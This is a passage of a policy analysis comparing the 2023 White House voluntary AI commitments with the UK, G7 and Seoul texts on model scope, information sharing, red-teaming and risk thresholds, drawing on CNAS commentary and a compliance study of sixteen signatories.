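| The trailing company's, scoring 90 | No | Yes | No |
| The trailing company's, scoring 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
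| Another from the leader, scoring 100 | No | No | Yes |
| Either company's, scoring 110 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul text covers every model that the July text did, plus models that equal the best. But the version the White House published in September also covers a trailing company's improvements, so Seoul isn't simply broader than that one. A company that signed both would have a duty to red-team the model scoring 90 under the September text but not under the Seoul text.

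The July wording could also set a fixed standard. If "currently released" means released as of July 2023, more new models would exceed that standard as the technology improves, and the promises would become much broader than they were at signing. The examples in the clause, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, give this reading some support.

Tim Fist of CNAS thought the July 2023 commitments would probably not apply to narrow systems, meaning those without GPT-4's breadth of abilities, and the Seoul definition covers only "general-purpose" AI. His colleague Caleb Withers gave the example of researchers who reversed the purpose of a drug-discovery tool so that it found thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool could be very dangerous without being near the frontier in general ability. The G7's looser term, "advanced AI systems", might include it, but the G7 code is only advisory.

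### Information sharing, from Washington to Seoul

Information sharing is the second White House commitment, and all four texts include it. The table shows the least a company could do under each text and still meet the commitment.

| Text | Who would receive information | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Companies and governments | Join or set up a forum, and engage with governments as appropriate |
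| UK paper | Governments, other developers, independent evaluators, customers and the public | Nothing, unless the company chose to adopt the practice |
| Hiroshima code | Other developers, governments, civil society, academics and the public | No duty; to follow the advice, join a forum, share safety information and report incidents |
| Seoul, list of practices | Not stated | Take some step towards sharing something |
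| Seoul, paragraph VII | The public, and home governments for confidential details | Publish an account of how it handles severe risks, and share further details as appropriate |

The July heading is quite specific about what information to share, covering risks to trust and safety, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards. But it only commits companies to "work toward" sharing, and the firm promise below it is to establish or join a forum that "can" help them exchange information. A company could join the forum and attend its meetings without ever disclosing a dangerous capability.

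The White House fact sheet, which CNAS reprinted with comments, made the information-sharing promise sound stronger than it did in the commitments themselves. The fact sheet said companies "commit to sharing information" with industry, governments, civil society and academia, whereas the commitments said they would work towards sharing it.

Even a weak promise may have had a practical use. Competitors that exchange information can get into trouble under antitrust law, and Ee and O'Brien thought that the White House's endorsement might ease that worry.

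The British paper combined information sharing with public reporting and sorted the material by recipient. Governments would receive the full version and the public would receive summaries. Other AI companies would receive a limited version, mostly lessons about managing risk, because details of particular models could be commercially sensitive. Evaluators would receive what they needed for their tests, and customers would learn which uses were forbidden. The UK Government suggested that companies report near misses as well as incidents, giving the date, the model involved and how the company could have avoided the problem.

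This version is by far the most useful for anyone designing a reporting system. A company that adopted all of it would have had far more to do than under the July text. But it was optional, and it acknowledged that the right government bodies to receive the information might not exist yet.

The G7 added evaluation reports to the July list of subjects and put "reporting of incidents" in the heading of action 4. The text below the heading never mentions incidents, so it doesn't define them or specify who should be told and how soon. The G7 also added that "such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights". It attached "as appropriate" to its advice to share information with public authorities, but not to this sentence.

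At Seoul, the item in the list shrank to five words, "to work toward information sharing". Paragraph VII is more demanding. Companies "will" be open with the public about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Each company judges this balance itself, but commercial sensitivity alone is not enough reason to withhold information. The British paper, by contrast, recommended leaving commercially sensitive details out of public reports.

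The wording weakens from "will" to "should" for details that companies can't publish, which they should still share with trusted actors, including their home governments. The paragraph has no provision for those governments to pass the details on. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, China did not sign the ministers' statement on developing shared thresholds. If Zhipu.ai, the Chinese company that signed the commitments, told its home government about a dangerous model, the other governments might never hear of it.

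Paragraph VII also covers different information from the July commitments, in which the companies agreed to work towards telling each other what they had learned about dangerous models and attempts to defeat safeguards. The Seoul paragraph is mainly about a company's own procedures. Sharing between competitors appears only in the five words of the list, and perhaps in paragraph V's promise to "contribute to" emerging best practice.

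Some evidence of how companies carried out the July version comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on material the companies had published by the end of 2024. All 16 belonged to a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Nine showed that they shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that clearly exchanged information about risks. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, got the point for sharing with government, because they had agreements giving the institute direct access to their models.

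Every company joined a forum, as the July text clearly required, but far fewer could show that they shared information, as the heading described. The low scores don't prove that companies failed to share information, because private sharing may leave no public trace. Still, one would expect this pattern from a text that uses its firm verb for joining a forum rather than for sharing information.

### Did repetition weaken the July promises?

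There is a good case that it did. Wang and colleagues turned the July commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, each taken from the original wording. By a rough count, the Seoul list contains the basis for only nine of them:

- internal red-teaming and external red-teaming
- cybersecurity for model weights and protection against insiders
- reports on capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses
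- work on the world's greatest challenges

The Seoul list omits the wording behind the other 21, including bounties, tools for detecting AI-generated content and the protection of children. A researcher using only that list would struggle to mark a company down for most of what it failed to do.

Some of the lost detail was vague, though. Two researchers separately scored every company on every test and disagreed on about a quarter of the results, largely because the July wording was ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, what a company would have to do to satisfy "advancing privacy", and Wang and colleagues doubted whether promises that general were meaningful at all.

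Detailed commitments didn't ensure compliance. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, one of the more concrete commitments. Some may have had good security and not disclosed it, but the detail let outsiders see what was missing from the public record. The Seoul list keeps that commitment's full heading without the detail, so a company could claim to "invest in cybersecurity" after almost any spending on it.

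The promises lost their detail in one edit, when the Seoul commitments returned to the White House headings. The detail did not wear away gradually through repetition, since the intervening G7 version is longer than the original.

### Or did Seoul keep them as a floor?

The other reading is that the Seoul commitments kept the July promises as a minimum and focused on thresholds and published frameworks. The best support for this is in the July text, where the companies stated that they intended their commitments to last until regulation replaced them. Nothing in the Seoul text cancels that, so on this reading, Seoul's shorter restatement doesn't weaken the July promises.

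Apple signed up to the July 2023 commitments in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, so the White House evidently still considered them in force. The details about watermarks, bounties and bias therefore still applied to the nine companies that had signed both texts.

At a minimum, the seven other Seoul companies committed only to the headings. Mistral, for example, promised to "incentivize" outsiders to report flaws but never promised a bounty, contest or prize.

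The newer paragraphs have more force than anything in the July text. They came with a deadline, a document anyone could look for and a promise to stop. Fist had wanted the July commitments to include ways for companies to prove they had met them, and Wang and colleagues later recommended that signatories report on their actions within about six months. The Seoul framework partly addresses both, although it covers severe risks and not the eight practices. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the text "more real than almost all other possible kinds of commitments", but he judged two of its eight paragraphs, V and VI, too abstract to evaluate.

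Paragraph IV may also address a problem that the July text left open. The third White House commitment covers only unreleased weights, so a company could still publish the weights of a dangerous model. The fact sheet said that companies would release weights "only when intended", which Paul Scharre of CNAS called "a gaping hole". He noted that someone had put an uncensored version of a Llama 2 variant online within a day of Meta's release. The Seoul text doesn't mention open release, but publishing the weights is a way of deploying a model, so a company that takes paragraph IV seriously has to consider what the model could do after other people remove its safeguards.

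The strength of the Seoul promises depends on where each company sets its risk thresholds, because a company with very high thresholds would almost never have to stop developing or deploying a model. The July 2023 promises were less ambitious, but they included a list of dangers that individual companies couldn't change.

The answer also depends on which harms matter most. Mark Warner, a US senator, wrote to AI companies that the July commitments were an important improvement but needed additions. He wanted companies to prevent AI from being used for biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, non-consensual intimate images, social scoring and some kinds of facial recognition. The Seoul thresholds clearly suit the weapons and may suit the cyberattacks, but they do little about the other harms.

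Suppose a company tests a new model covered by both texts and finds two faults. The model gives a beginner real help in making a nerve agent, and it marks down job applicants from one ethnic group. Under the July text, the company should have looked for both faults and discussed them in a public report, leaving out the dangerous details, but it could release the model with either fault. Under the Seoul text, the company should not release the model unless it can bring the nerve agent risk below its threshold. The bias would probably not count as a severe risk, and a company that had signed only at Seoul would have no specific duty to look for it.

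The promises on severe risks became stronger, at least for companies that set meaningful thresholds. The promises on bias, privacy and marking AI content stayed the same for companies that had already signed in Washington, but companies that joined later promised much less in these areas.
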